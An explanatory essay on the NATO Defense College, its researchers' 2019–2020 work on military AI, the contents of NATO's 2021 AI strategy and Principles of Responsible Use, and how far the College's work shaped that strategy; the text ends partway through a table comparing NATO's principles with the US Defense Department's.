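# The NATO Defense College and NATO's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy

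## What is the NATO Defense College, and what did NATO adopt in 2021?

The NATO Defense College (NDC) in Rome is a school for senior officers, diplomats and civilian officials, run by NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states. Its small Research Division publishes papers on questions facing the Alliance, some of which have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. In October 2021, NATO defence ministers adopted the Alliance's first AI strategy, built around six commitments called the Principles of Responsible Use.

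### The College and its Research Division

General Dwight Eisenhower, then commander of NATO's forces in Europe, called for the NATO Defense College in 1951, and it moved to Rome in 1966. According to its *Mission*, the College serves the Alliance "primarily through senior-level education". Its two additional objectives are research and engagement with member states, partners and outside bodies. The research should deal with matters of interest to the Alliance and also support the College's own courses.

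The NATO Defense College's main course lasts 22 weeks, and a second one, for regional cooperation, lasts ten. Officials who cannot be away that long can take modules of one or two weeks. Nearly 9,000 people from more than 60 countries, including partner states in the Middle East, North Africa and elsewhere, have graduated from the two long courses. The college prepares them for leading posts in NATO, in NATO-related work at home and in other multinational organisations. A typical day starts with a lecture and ends with a small-group discussion. Much of the training is practice in negotiating towards a consensus, which is how NATO makes decisions.

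The College is a small institution. The NATO Defense College's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending for 2025 at 14.5 million euros. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), by the Alliance's own board of auditors, gives total expenses of 16.1 million euros for 2024. That total includes outreach work paid for by another NATO budget and study trips paid for by course members' governments. The College spent 13.5 million from its own budget, so the difference between 16.1 and 14.5 million is not evidence of a cut. Both totals also understate the cost of running the College, at least if the 2025 figure follows the same accounting rules, because member states supply the military staff and Italy lends the land and buildings free of charge. At the end of 2024, the College had filled 133 of its 156 authorised posts.

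The College is a military body under NATO's Military Committee, where senior officers represent the member states. Its head, the Commandant, reports to the committee's chair through the Director General of the International Military Staff. The College's mission statement lists "policy support" among its activities, but the College has no vote on policy. Member governments decide policy through their ministers and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body.

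The Research Division is a small part of the NATO Defense College, which is itself small. The College's *Researchers* page lists a director, a deputy, four senior researchers and twenty non-resident fellows. One fellow, Andrea Gilli, led the College's work on AI before the strategy. The division's director, Gaub (2024), describes its job as strategic research that looks two to five years ahead and helps NATO's decision-makers by "expanding policy options, raising awareness, and testing new ideas". Its researchers also lecture and help design the courses, and she considers the College's staff and students as much its audience as the Alliance's leaders.

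The division's publications have focused more on foresight since the AI strategy. In 2018 it launched the NDC Policy Brief, a series for policy-makers in NATO and its member states, with Tardy's *The internal nature of the Alliance's cohesion*. It published longer studies as Research Papers, including *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), on how NATO should prepare for AI. More recently it has sorted its output into four series, listed on the NATO Defense College's *Publications-old* page: one on wars and how they might develop, one on strategies and doctrines, one on possible futures, and one on what past forecasts can teach.

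These papers do not state NATO policy. A conference report by Becker, Reisinger and colleagues (2015) carries a notice that the views in it are the authors' responsibility and "do not necessarily reflect the opinions" of the College or of NATO. Lasconjarias and Larsen's *NATO's Response to Hybrid Threats*, a book in another College series, opens with nearly the same notice. Neither publication is about AI, but finding similar notices in two separate series suggests a general rule. A recommendation in a College paper is best read as advice from a researcher whom NATO employs. It becomes evidence of NATO's position only if a NATO body adopts it.

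The College itself makes larger claims for its research. In the 2025 annual report, the then Commandant, Lieutenant General Max Nielsen, wrote that the division's work "now informs strategic discussions" at NATO Headquarters, in both of NATO's strategic commands and in member capitals, and that it is "actively shaping exercises, wargames, and senior decision-making". He added that a new method of tracking impact had found strong engagement from key audiences. Nielsen was assessing his own institution, and his review does not name a decision that a College paper changed. Engagement is also weaker evidence than influence, since an official can read a study with interest and change nothing. His claims may well be true of 2025 without showing how NATO wrote its AI strategy four years earlier.

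### A foundation with nearly the same name

The NATO Defense College Foundation is a separate organisation from the College. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *NATO Defense College Foundation* entry describes it as an independent think tank that the Alliance officially recognises. The NATO Defense College Foundation (2026) describes its work as high-level events, publications and advanced training. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar, the College's website links to the Foundation, and the College attached the Foundation's activity report to its own annual report for 2025.

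The confusion matters here because the Foundation also published a paper on NATO and AI in 2021, Berger's *The Alliance in the loop*. Berger argued that NATO should settle which AI applications it needs, identify each member's strengths, avoid duplicating the work of national agencies and promote common standards. He was a junior fellow of the Foundation, so the paper is not College research. He did draw on the College's work, taking a list of priorities that began with ethical principles from *NATO-Mation* and basing his definition of AI partly on a Foundation conference at which Andrea Gilli had spoken. His paper therefore shows that someone outside the College had read its work, but it cannot be counted as a second, independent College source for the same recommendations.

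### From the 2019 roadmap to the 2021 strategy

NATO first addressed AI as one of several "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), its name for new technologies that may change how wars are fought. In London in December 2019, NATO leaders agreed a roadmap for work on seven EDTs: AI, data, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic systems and space. According to the German Marshall Fund's June 2021 policy brief *Innovation as Adaptation*, the first version came from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the Alliance's forces for the future.

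In 2020 NATO set up new bodies to carry out the roadmap. The Innovation Board, under the Deputy Secretary General, brought together senior civilian and military leaders and presented white papers on each of the priority technologies. A new Innovation Unit worked at headquarters. In July the Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, appointed an advisory group of twelve experts from companies and universities, and by September it was making recommendations to the Board. When *NATO-Mation* appeared in December 2020, several other bodies were already advising NATO on the same subject.

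In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed a general EDT strategy called "Foster and Protect". NATO says members would foster a coherent approach to developing and adopting technologies with both civilian and military uses, and would have a forum to help protect those technologies from being used against them by adversaries. In March the advisory group published its first annual report, which called, among other things, for a network of innovation centres and new ways of financing innovation.

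At the Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders agreed to create an accelerator and an investment fund. Stoltenberg had proposed a more ambitious "Defense Innovation Initiative" in February. The German Marshall Fund reports that his proposal met political obstacles, and that members settled on the accelerator as a more flexible arrangement that each could choose to join.

The accelerator is DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, a NATO body that runs competitions on defence and security problems. It gives the winning companies grants without taking a share of the business, along with mentors and access to test centres. There were more than 180 of these centres by mid-2025, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025).

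The NATO Innovation Fund is a one-billion-euro venture capital fund that invests over 15 years in start-ups whose technologies have defence and security uses. Every NATO member has a representative on DIANA's board, but the fund belongs to only some members. In June 2025 there were 24 of them, not including the United States, Canada or France.

The AI strategy came somewhat later than observers had expected. The German Marshall Fund's brief gave June as the likely month. In mid-July, NATO (2021) wrote in a note on a technology summit in the United States that it was still "finalizing" the text, but that principles of responsible use would be at the core. Work that appeared in the second half of 2021 therefore came too late to have put principles at the centre of the strategy, though it may have affected the wording.

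Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021 and approved NATO's first policy on the use of data at the same meeting. In its announcement, NATO (2021) called AI the most pervasive of the seven technologies and promised strategies for the other six with the same ethical approach.

### What the strategy contains

NATO has published only a summary of the strategy, which lists four aims. The first is to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI for defence and security. The second is to speed up the adoption of AI in military capabilities and improve interoperability, the ability of the members' forces and systems to work together. The third is to protect and monitor the Alliance's AI technologies and its ability to innovate, which includes turning the principles into practice. The fourth is to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states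 and others.

The principles apply to every type of AI application and at every stage of its life, from development to use. The six commitments are these:

- Lawfulness: members and NATO will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, as applicable.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will develop and use it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and there must be clear human responsibility, so that someone can be held to account.
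- Explainability and traceability: AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent. This includes reviewable methods, sources and procedures, and checks on the system by NATO or by the member state.
- Reliability: each application will have explicit, well-defined uses. Testing of its safety, security and robustness will cover those uses and continue throughout its life.
- Governability: an application will do what its makers intended and allow appropriate interaction between people and machines. Its operators must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
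- Bias mitigation: members and NATO will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in data sets. Elsewhere in the summary NATO mentions bias over gender, ethnicity and personal attributes.

Some of this is fairly concrete. A system with no defined use, or no way to switch it off, would plainly fall short. But "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in three of the six principles, and the summary does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It also does not mention autonomous weapons or require that a person approve each use of force, so governments with quite different views on those questions could all sign it.

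The principles also have modest legal standing. NATO describes them as "a baseline" for members, some of which already had national principles, and as a foundation for more detailed practices to come. They do not affect or supersede existing national or international obligations, so a member with stricter rules keeps those rules, and the law of war still binds its forces. NATO attributes the principles to its members' approaches and to work in international forums. The summary does not mention the College.

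The summary describes two main ways to put all this into practice. The first is national AI test centres, which "could support" NATO's ambitions under the accelerator, which had not yet been built. The centres would develop best practices for members and help with interoperability and information security. The second is assessment. NATO promises to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI capabilities. As written, that promise covers NATO's own deployments but does not clearly extend to the armed forces of individual members, which own most of the Alliance's weapons and would do most of the deploying.

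The remaining commitments deal mostly with security. Members should develop certification requirements for AI, including security audits that stress-test systems, because adversaries will look for weaknesses to exploit. Members will also try to counter disinformation that stirs up public distrust of military AI. NATO will hold regular high-level talks with technology companies and work with civilian standards bodies, because it believes companies and universities lead the development of AI.

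It is hard to judge how much more the full text contains. The German Marshall Fund's brief, from four months before the ministers met, said the coming AI and data strategies would set five-year goals for development and deployment. The public summary has no such goals, deadlines or budget. Either the goals are in the unpublished part or NATO dropped them before October. The summary also doesn't name a body to apply the principles. NATO created one, the Data and AI Review Board, a year later and revised the strategy in 2024.

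## What did the College's researchers argue about AI before the strategy?

Before the strategy, the College's researchers argued that AI would change warfare more slowly than many people feared, and that NATO should use the time to prepare. Andrea Gilli, who led this work, expected NATO to have more trouble with data, skills and organisation than with the technology. His advice became more specific over time. In February 2019 he called on NATO to start preparing, and by late 2020 he and his colleagues were discussing trial projects, training and shared goals.

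In December 2018, Dufour warned in *Will artificial intelligence challenge NATO interoperability?* (2018) that members might adopt AI unevenly, which would make it harder for their forces to work together. He expected AI to matter more than other new technologies because it multiplies their effects. The same month, the College held a conference on autonomous systems in war. The more than 25 speakers and guests discussed people's biases in dealing with machines, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and whether armed forces should change how they recruit and train, according to *The Future of Warfare and Autonomous Systems* (NATO Defense College, 2018).

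### The 2019 brief and three fears about AI

In *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, Gilli (2019) tried to calm three fears: that AI would suddenly shift wealth between countries, that it would suddenly shift military power, and that machines would escalate crises into wars. He accepted that the technology was moving fast. Processors were becoming more powerful, software was improving through deep neural networks, and by his figures 90 per cent of all digital data was less than two years old. But he argued that technologies can improve quickly and still take decades to change economies and armies.

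On wealth, Gilli argued that a sudden shift happens only if a technology quickly changes how countries create wealth and only some countries can adopt it quickly. The first condition is historically rare. The steam engine took about 100 years to have its full effect, and computers, introduced in the early 1950s, did not noticeably raise productivity until the mid-1990s. Both depended on improvements in other technologies and changes in infrastructure and social habits. Gilli conceded that electricity and the fuel engine had much faster effects, but argued that such technologies also become available quickly, so few countries are left behind. A government that spends heavily on one may even subsidise its rivals.

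He had several replies to the military fear. If anyone can easily turn commercial AI into military power, nobody can keep a lasting advantage, because competitors will copy it or find a counter. Winning takes skill and good tactics as well as equipment, and commercial products are easy to defeat because they weren't designed for combat. New military technologies also tend to have serious flaws at first. In the mid-19th century the French navy tried to offset British superiority with steam engines, iron hulls and explosive shells. Steam freed ships from the wind but limited their endurance, iron hulls sank when hit, and the shells had a shorter range than solid shot. These inventions took almost a century to transform naval warfare.

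Gilli expected AI to have similar trouble. Small software errors can cause a mission to fail, software was already the main source of delays and cost overruns in buying weapons, and an enemy can feed a system false data. He concluded that competent armed forces would deploy intelligent machines only as they solved these problems.

On escalation, he pointed out that automation in war is old. Late 19th-century torpedoes corrected their own depth and course, and mechanical devices calculated the aim of early 20th-century naval guns. The economic argument that follows is the most useful part of the brief.

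A complement is something people use together with a product, so when the product becomes cheaper and they use more of it, they need more of the complement too. His example is drones, which made live video from distant places much easier to get. Armed forces then needed far more bandwidth to carry the video and more analysts to watch it. Without enough of both, a force can't make full use of a large fleet, even if the drones are cheap. He expected AI to create the same kind of shortage, and a worse one the more disruptive it proved. He wrote that an algorithm could still misread an enemy and start a spiral of escalation, but that people who worry about this are assuming that countries have battle-proven autonomous systems with all the complements in place.

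Gilli also used the argument from complements to advise NATO to start a process he called "NATO-mation", or preparing for the age of intelligent machines. He argued that this would let the Alliance preserve its military superiority by improving its technology and industry, start dealing with shortages of infrastructure and talent, and make sure its values influenced how people used the machines. He didn't propose a budget, a deadline or a body to lead the work.

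He was also relaxed about rivals. He suggested that President Putin's remarks about AI as a way to control the world may have been meant to cause panic, since Russia lacked the technological base to compete. He said NATO should encourage Russia if it wanted to move money from nuclear weapons to "unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective technologies".

### What AI progress has done to the argument

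The comparison with steam now looks like a poor guide to the speed of AI itself. By 2026 AI systems could write working software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, which very few people expected in early 2019. Engineers had to build each steam engine and supply it with coal, while a company can release a new AI model worldwide in a day, on computers that users already own. Electricity, which Gilli treated as the exception, may be a better comparison, though AI may move faster than electricity did.

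Gilli expected AI to increase the demand for skilled people, whose work complements it. AI progress also complicates this argument, because AI increasingly does the work of some of these people. A model that interprets drone video reduces the need for analysts, and one that writes and checks code may ease the software delays that Gilli expected to get worse.

Other complements are harder to replace, including secure networks, usable military data, realistic testing and commanders who know when to trust a system. The historical comparison holds up best here. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes a tool called AI FELIX that classifies and labels documents. It has spread to several NATO commands and should eventually support more than 20,000 users. The command has added a digital assistant that answers questions using NATO's documents. These tools are useful, but they do office work,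 which is well short of what AI can do. Armed forces have adopted AI faster under the pressure of war, notably in Ukraine, so the delay depends partly on how badly they need it.

Two of Gilli's replies were weak even in 2019. In one, he wrote that if AI spreads easily, nobody can keep a lasting military advantage. That addresses the fear that a rival will gain a permanent lead, but not the fear that rivals will catch up. NATO already had the advantage, and the brief's stated goal was to preserve it, so a technology that erased it would be bad for the Alliance.

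In his reply on escalation, he also assumed that a system must work well before it can be dangerous. But a government in a hurry could deploy an unreliable system, and the system's mistakes could make a crisis worse because it had not been tested in battle. The torpedo comparison does little to support his argument, since a torpedo corrects its course without judging what an enemy intends.

Later research partly supports his view that automation is not a danger in itself. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports on a workshop about an imaginary mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The workshop found that escalation depended on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties. But it also found that military AI was likely to increase speed and uncertainty, and that people were the most vulnerable element. Faster, less certain decisions could plausibly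 lead to the accidents he played down.

### People, machines and copying

The College published two more works on AI in December 2019, the month NATO leaders agreed their technology roadmap. The first, *The Brain and the Processor*, edited by Gilli (2019), was a collection on the difficulties people have in working with machines, a theme of the conference a year earlier. One chapter, by Marsan and Hill, dealt with international law and military uses of AI.

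The legal questions were also political. In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Hill wrote that NATO's discussions were still at an early stage and that it had no agreed policy on AI. He saw a serious risk that disagreements about the technology would hamper cooperation. This danger differed from the one Dufour had described. Members could buy the same systems and still be unable to use them together if one government considered a use lawful and another did not.

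The other December work was *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, a policy brief by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, a researcher at the technical university ETH Zürich. It addressed the worry that rivals would copy NATO's best weapons, or get round them with cheaper technologies such as AI, quantum computing and 3D printing. Gilli and Gilli (2019) replied that modern weapons have become so complex that copying, improving on and disrupting them have all become harder. This is especially true of ships and aircraft that must survive against a capable enemy.

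The brief drew on their longer academic article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). In it, they argued that growing complexity had cancelled out the help that globalisation and better communications give to imitators. They concluded that China would not easily or soon erode the United States' lead in military technology.

Gilli and Gilli recommended that NATO make defence investment more targeted, draw more on each member's industrial strengths, and experiment with new technologies so that forces could adopt them later. This advice was a little more practical than the February brief.

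Their brief makes a much stronger case about which countries can build the best stealth fighters than about which will have good military AI. Building a modern fighter takes experience with engines, materials and radar that a rival cannot get from stolen plans. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies let anyone download their models, so a competent rival has much less catching up to do. Fitting AI into a weapon and making it work in combat is still hard, so the argument from complexity does apply to that stage.

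### Two discussions in 2020

In February 2020 the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an independent think tank in Rome, held a two-day workshop on military technology in collaboration with the College. Barberini (2020) summarised the discussion in *Military Technology* without naming the participants, so readers cannot tell which views came from College staff.

Much of the workshop was about the gap between the United States and Europe, a more specific form of Dufour's worry about interoperability. Participants said that around 90 per cent of information technology companies were American, which makes sense only as a measure of size or market value. They noted that traditional defence companies spent 2 to 3 per cent on research and development, against about 10 per cent at technology companies. They thought that if this continued, the United States would have "digitalized" armed forces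 and the Europeans would be left with secondary tasks.

They were more worried about China than Gilli and Gilli were. They thought China had the people and money to become a leader in almost every field, especially AI and 5G, while Russia could hope to lead in only one or two. NATO's forces therefore risked losing their technological superiority in some areas. Both views can be right if China is far behind in complex weapons but strong in digital technology, though the brief's reassurance would then cover much less.

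Armed forces often keep a platform for decades and update its software, but a computer designed 30 years ago may not run a new program properly. Workshop participants wanted governments to replace their step-by-step way of buying hardware with a more flexible way of buying software. They said this change had begun in the United States but not in Europe.

Participants also discussed DARPA, the American military research agency, which hires around 100 researchers for four or five years at a time. It expects most of its projects to fail but runs them anyway because the few successes can be breakthroughs. Participants saw no progress towards a European equivalent.

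Barberini lists no formal recommendations but reports several suggestions. Defence companies should work more closely with civilian technology companies. Pilots and other users should help write tactics for new equipment, since they learn what it can really do. European governments should agree on one strategy instead of funding rival programmes, as they were doing with two future fighter aircraft. Participants also thought that an operator needs a good interface more than an understanding of the technology behind it. That is sensible for routine work but riskier with AI, because an operator who doesn't know how a system can fail may not notice a failure.

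Gilli later wrote a report on another discussion, held on 17 November 2020 at an online conference organised by Allied Command Transformation, the University of Bologna and IAI. The report appears in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro (2021). It covers what a working group said, so the views in it are not necessarily Gilli's own.

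The group disagreed about whether AI was a revolution or a gradual change. Some members wanted extensive reforms. Others thought NATO would have to move gradually in any case, because it makes decisions by consensus. They warned that earlier enthusiasm for the "revolution in military affairs" had led to some questionable policies.

The College's researchers did not expect AI to make decisions for the North Atlantic Council any time soon, partly because people are reluctant to give up control. They also argued that machine learning predicts well when it has plenty of data, but political decisions often depend on judgement, which is difficult to turn into data. AI has since become much better at discussing political questions, but better models do not remove people's reluctance to give up control.

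The need for consensus also causes problems well below that level. Members have different rules on privacy and data sharing, which limits the data available to the Alliance and makes it harder for their systems to work together. They may also want different things from AI. Some governments might use it only to improve logistics, others for intelligence and surveillance, and others to redesign their forces. The group considered a debate on ethics essential, both to reach agreement and to strengthen the Alliance's political bonds.

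One participant suggested sorting uses of AI by how much control people have over the setting:

- Enterprise AI does office work such as personnel and finance, where failures are easier to predict and do less harm.
- Mission support AI covers uses such as maintenance and logistics in the field, where conditions vary more.
- Operational AI helps with missions directly, for example by detecting targets or defending networks, and its failures matter more.

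This is a helpful way to think about risk, and more precise than asking whether NATO should adopt "AI". It also suggests where a cautious alliance would start.

The group raised the idea of NATO providing cloud computing to its members, much as it operates surveillance aircraft for them. It also suggested a forum to strengthen NATO's weak ties with AI companies. But group members noted that NATO has a smaller staff and budget than the European Union and cannot pass laws. National governments make most decisions on defence.

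### *NATO-Mation*, December 2020

The College published its main study of AI before the strategy, *NATO-Mation: Strategies for Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 December 2020. Andrea Gilli wrote it with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. The study discussed how NATO could lead, whereas in the first brief, in 2019, Andrea Gilli had mainly explained why NATO should not be afraid of AI.

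General André Lanata, then head of Allied Command Transformation, made a point much like the argument from complements in his foreword to the study by Gilli and colleagues. He wrote that the technology mattered less than the "across-the-board transformational effort" needed to benefit from it. Civilian companies were developing AI and would keep selling it to NATO's rivals as well as its members, so an advantage would go to the forces that learned to use it before it became obsolete. NATO's slow procurement was a handicap.

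Gilli and colleagues proposed a "3S" strategy. Lanata described his command's motto, "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up", as a concrete way to phrase it, though he did not spell out the three S's. Following the motto means trying AI on a limited problem, checking that it works, and then extending it to the rest of the organisation.

A small trial costs little and does little damage if it fails. It can also reveal that something the system needs is missing, such as data in the right format or staff who trust the results, before NATO has spent a great deal. An alliance of sovereign governments may find it easier to agree to a trial than to a large programme, and a successful trial gives hesitant members a working example.

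Scaling up is difficult because a project team can prepare its own data and choose enthusiastic users, while a whole command has old computers, security rules and staff with other work to do. Lanata stressed that scaling up needs proper funding, which he had asked for many times. AI also progresses so quickly that if a trial and its approval take two years, NATO may end up extending a system that is already out of date. The approach works only if the Alliance can replace the AI model in a project without starting the process again.

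The working group's report offers more detail on what the College wanted NATO to do. In November 2020 the group discussed what Gilli called "a recent report" by the College. He did not give its title, but it was probably *NATO-Mation*, which came out a month after the meeting and before the volume with his report. As Lucarelli and colleagues record, the group considered these steps:

- NATO could appoint an "AI champion" to help members understand and adopt AI. The champion would begin with small projects to test whether a solution worked, and later help with training.
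- NATO could help members set goals for their AI capabilities and draw up a plan to reach them. It had done something similar in the Prague Capabilities Commitment and the Cyber Defence Pledge.
- NATO could make more use of wargames, simulations and experiments, since it is the one place where the members' military and political bodies all meet.

Gilli does not clearly separate the College's proposals from the group's additions. But the small projects closely match "3S", so at least that part very likely came from the study.

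The champion is a modest and probably realistic proposal. NATO can't order its members to adopt AI, but many of the smaller ones lack experts and would benefit from advice. It is less clear what the champion could do about an uninterested member. Goals put more pressure on governments, because others can see whether they have met them. But goals are harder to write for AI than for conventional weapons. A planner can count tanks, but learns little from counting AI systems about whether anyone uses them well. The working group similarly said that NATO's defence planning process would have an important but difficult role.

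The group discussed both recruiting talent and educating officers. Armed forces would have to attract people with unfamiliar skills, who may want different rewards from those of a normal military career. Senior officers would also need to understand the technology. An American government commission on AI had suggested that the College could teach the subject at the strategic level. This was an obvious role for the College given its students, but College researchers who recommended more education were recommending a service their employer provides.

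Keeping talented people depends partly on organisation. Gilli and colleagues wrote of innovators being "protected and nurtured", and Lanata said his command had created a branch that did this. Protection makes sense because daily operations usually take priority over experiments. The working group saw that problem in NATO's structure, where the command that runs current operations gets more political attention than the one that prepares for the future. But a protected branch can also become isolated. If its staff rarely work with the people who run operations, they may build things that nobody else wants, and "3S" would not get past the first S.

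The advice on data was less developed. The working group said the obstacle was that members have different rules and do not fully share their data. Lanata called for a strategic approach to data, computing capacity and communication channels. Neither explained how to persuade a government to share data it considers sensitive. A system meant for the whole Alliance cannot avoid this question, though small projects can for a while by using data that NATO already owns.

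Ethics came first in the list of priorities that Berger later took from the study for his own paper at the Foundation. This order is practical, because agreement on principles makes the other proposals easier to carry out. Members that disagree about acceptable uses will find it hard to train together, share systems or set common goals. Lanata was more impatient, and said that ethical reflection was essential but "must not slow us down" in research and development. The two positions are compatible when NATO is testing software that sorts documents, but they are harder to reconcile for a system that selects targets, because its designers make many of the choices that the principles are supposed to govern before the research is finished.

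## Did the College's work shape the strategy and its principles?

The College's researchers probably had little effect on the wording of NATO's AI principles. Most of that wording closely follows principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020, ten months before the College published *NATO-Mation*. The College had a better chance of affecting the wider debate. The head of Allied Command Transformation welcomed the study as support for his own proposals, and one of its co-authors later worked on AI policy at NATO headquarters. But no public evidence connects any College recommendation to a particular decision in the strategy.

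### What would count as influence

If the College influenced the strategy, NATO might have cited or commissioned its papers, hired their authors, or adopted an idea the College had proposed first. The lack of a citation is only weak evidence against influence, because the summary NATO published cites no research at all. Its one footnote defines "private sector".

General André Lanata, who led Allied Command Transformation, called *NATO-Mation* an "initiative" by Andrea Gilli. This suggests that Gilli chose the subject himself and was not responding to a request from headquarters, which would have shown that officials wanted the College's advice.

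A shared idea is good evidence of influence only if it is unusual. By 2020 many people were advising armed forces to work with technology companies and recruit AI specialists, so NATO could have reached the same conclusions without the College. The evidence would be much stronger if NATO had adopted something specific, such as the "AI champion" that Gilli's conference report discussed.

### The two forewords

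Lanata's foreword to the study by Gilli and colleagues is the best evidence for the College's influence. He praised the study as work "to inform the establishment of a NATO AI strategy" and wrote that many of its proposals "closely match" his command's efforts, above all the command's contribution to that strategy. So a very senior officer knew and approved of the College's proposals ten months before ministers adopted the strategy.

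But the match has several possible explanations. The command may have taken ideas from the College, or both may have taken them from the same reports and conferences. They may also have thought alike because they faced the same problem of companies developing AI quickly while NATO bought it slowly. The College may even have learned from the command. Lanata wrote that his command had been reforming itself for two years, but did not say whether its motto or the College's "3S" approach came first.

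He ended by writing that the study "comes in handy to make our case" for continuing this work. Such support is useful to a commander who wants money and attention, but it means the College was strengthening an argument the command was already making.

The command's own influence on the strategy is also uncertain. Lanata wanted a strategy that would help NATO out-think and outpace its adversaries, improve decisions at every level, get more from its most important capabilities and make the organisation more agile. Of the four aims NATO published, only the one about adopting AI faster is close to his list. Even if the College shaped the command's contribution, much of it may not have reached the final text.

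Antonio Missiroli, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, wrote the foreword to *The Brain and the Processor*, the 2019 volume that Gilli edited. His division mattered a great deal for AI because it contained the Innovation Unit and the Data Policy Unit, according to the Martens Centre (2022), a think tank in Brussels.

Missiroli wrote that AI and related technologies would change how NATO operates, but that nobody knew exactly when or how. He cited Roy Amara's "law" that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term, which fits Gilli's view that AI would change warfare slowly. He also expected the technologies to raise "important questions about values and norms". His comments show that the College had the attention of the relevant official, but they are weak evidence that its work shaped the strategy,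 which ministers adopted almost two years later.

Officials at headquarters also contributed to the College's work. Steven Hill was NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, and he notes that he wrote his chapter in the 2019 volume with Nadia Marsan, a colleague from his office. Missiroli co-wrote a College policy brief on the pandemic in November 2020. When a College publication matched headquarters' views, the reason may have been that people from headquarters helped write it.

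### People who moved between the two

Zoe Stanley-Lockman, a co-author of *NATO-Mation*, later worked at NATO headquarters. In June 2022 she gave a presentation as a member of the Innovation Unit at a session on new technologies and the AI principles (NATO, 2022). She had joined the study from outside the College. The *Zoe Stanley-Lockman* page of PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, lists a post at a university institute in Singapore and an earlier one at the European Union's security studies institute.

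Stanley-Lockman probably arrived too late to influence the strategy much. In August 2021, two months before ministers adopted it, she was still writing about it from outside, in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a report for a research centre at Georgetown University. The report said that NATO "is expected" to give guidance on responsible use, and that accountability and transparency "may feature". Her move matters more for how NATO put the principles into practice. Her knowledge of the subject also came from several employers besides the College.

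Edward Hunter Christie had a much more direct role. He was deputy head of the Innovation Unit until 2020 and the lead author of NATO's white paper on AI that year. In 2021 he was the lead consultant on the strategy, according to his Aspen Institute biography. He also knew of the College's work, or at least could easily have known of it. According to the volume edited by Lucarelli and colleagues, he and Gilli were in the same working group in November 2020. Christie wrote a paper on the difficulties of adopting AI, and Gilli wrote the group's report.

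Gilli's report included a suggestion from one participant in that meeting to sort military AI into enterprise, mission support and operational uses. The same three categories appear in the strategy, so someone who compared only those two texts might wrongly conclude that NATO took the idea from the College.

But a week after the conference, NATO (2020) published an article in which the deputy head of the Innovation Unit used the categories and credited them to a 2019 report by RAND, an American think tank. So the idea reached both the College and the strategy from elsewhere, and Christie may well have been the participant who suggested it.

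One passage in the same article resembles Gilli's work. The author argued that data, skilled people and computing infrastructure are "far more complements than they are substitutes", so NATO must invest in all three. Complements had been the central idea of Gilli's February 2019 brief. The author may have read it, but complements are a standard idea in economics, and he used them to discuss how to divide spending, whereas Gilli used them to explain why AI would spread slowly.

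### The College's advice beside the strategy

The advice the College gave before the strategy was mostly about companies, skilled people, data, speed and ethics. All five subjects appear in NATO's published summary of the strategy, but mostly without the College's specific proposals.

The College's work and the strategy match most closely on relations with companies. NATO recognises "the leading role of the civil private sector and academia" and promises regular high-level talks with technology firms. Gilli's working group had suggested a forum for such contacts. However, Gilli attributed the idea to the group, and other advisers to NATO also wanted closer ties with companies.

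NATO asks for "a capable workforce" with both technical and policy expertise. The summary doesn't cover how to recruit these people, protect innovators from daily business or teach senior officers about AI. A summary that drew heavily on the College's work might at least have mentioned education.

The strategy also calls for a "robust, relevant, secure data infrastructure", much as Lanata had. The summary does not cover the obstacles to data sharing that the working group raised, though NATO may have dealt with them in its separate data policy.

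The strategy's summary includes the aim to "accelerate and mainstream" the adoption of AI, but not the methods proposed for doing so: the "3S", an AI champion and a plan to reform procurement. Lanata had wanted NATO to begin by buying mature commercial products to show that AI was useful. The closest the summary comes to this is a brief reference to "AI Use Cases", which could mean either trial projects or a list of applications.

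Much of the strategy's material on security, such as the audits and the response to disinformation, has no clear counterpart in the College's advice. In 2019 Gilli mentioned enemy interference with AI systems to explain why armed forces would adopt them slowly, whereas NATO treated it as a reason to test and certify the systems.

The strategy differs most from Lanata's foreword in its treatment of ethics. Lanata warned that ethical reflection must not slow research, and he expected NATO to identify the ethical issues as it went along. Ten months later, NATO put its principles "at the forefront" of the strategy and applied them to the development of AI as well as its use.

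The College's position may have been closer to the final strategy than Lanata's, since its study put ethical principles at the top of its priorities. But the Innovation Unit's deputy head had also made a good case for them in the November 2020 article. He argued that adopting AI and using it responsibly would support each other, because a principle such as governability gives engineers something specific to design and test, and their work would in turn make the principles more precise. The strategy is closer to this argument than to Lanata's warning.

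The disagreement with Lanata is also smaller than it looks. He could probably have accepted NATO's decision to agree on six general commitments and leave the detailed practices for later, since this allowed research to continue in the meantime.

### Where the principles came from

The most important of the "Allied approaches" that NATO credits for its principles was American. In August 2021 the United States was still the only country that had formally adopted ethical principles for military AI, according to Stanley-Lockman. Its five principles match five of NATO's six:

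| NATO, 2021 | US Defense Department, 2020 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | The US treats existing law as the basis for all five |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | NATO adds accountability to the name |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | NATO adds explainability |
| Reliability | Reliable | NATO mentions certification |
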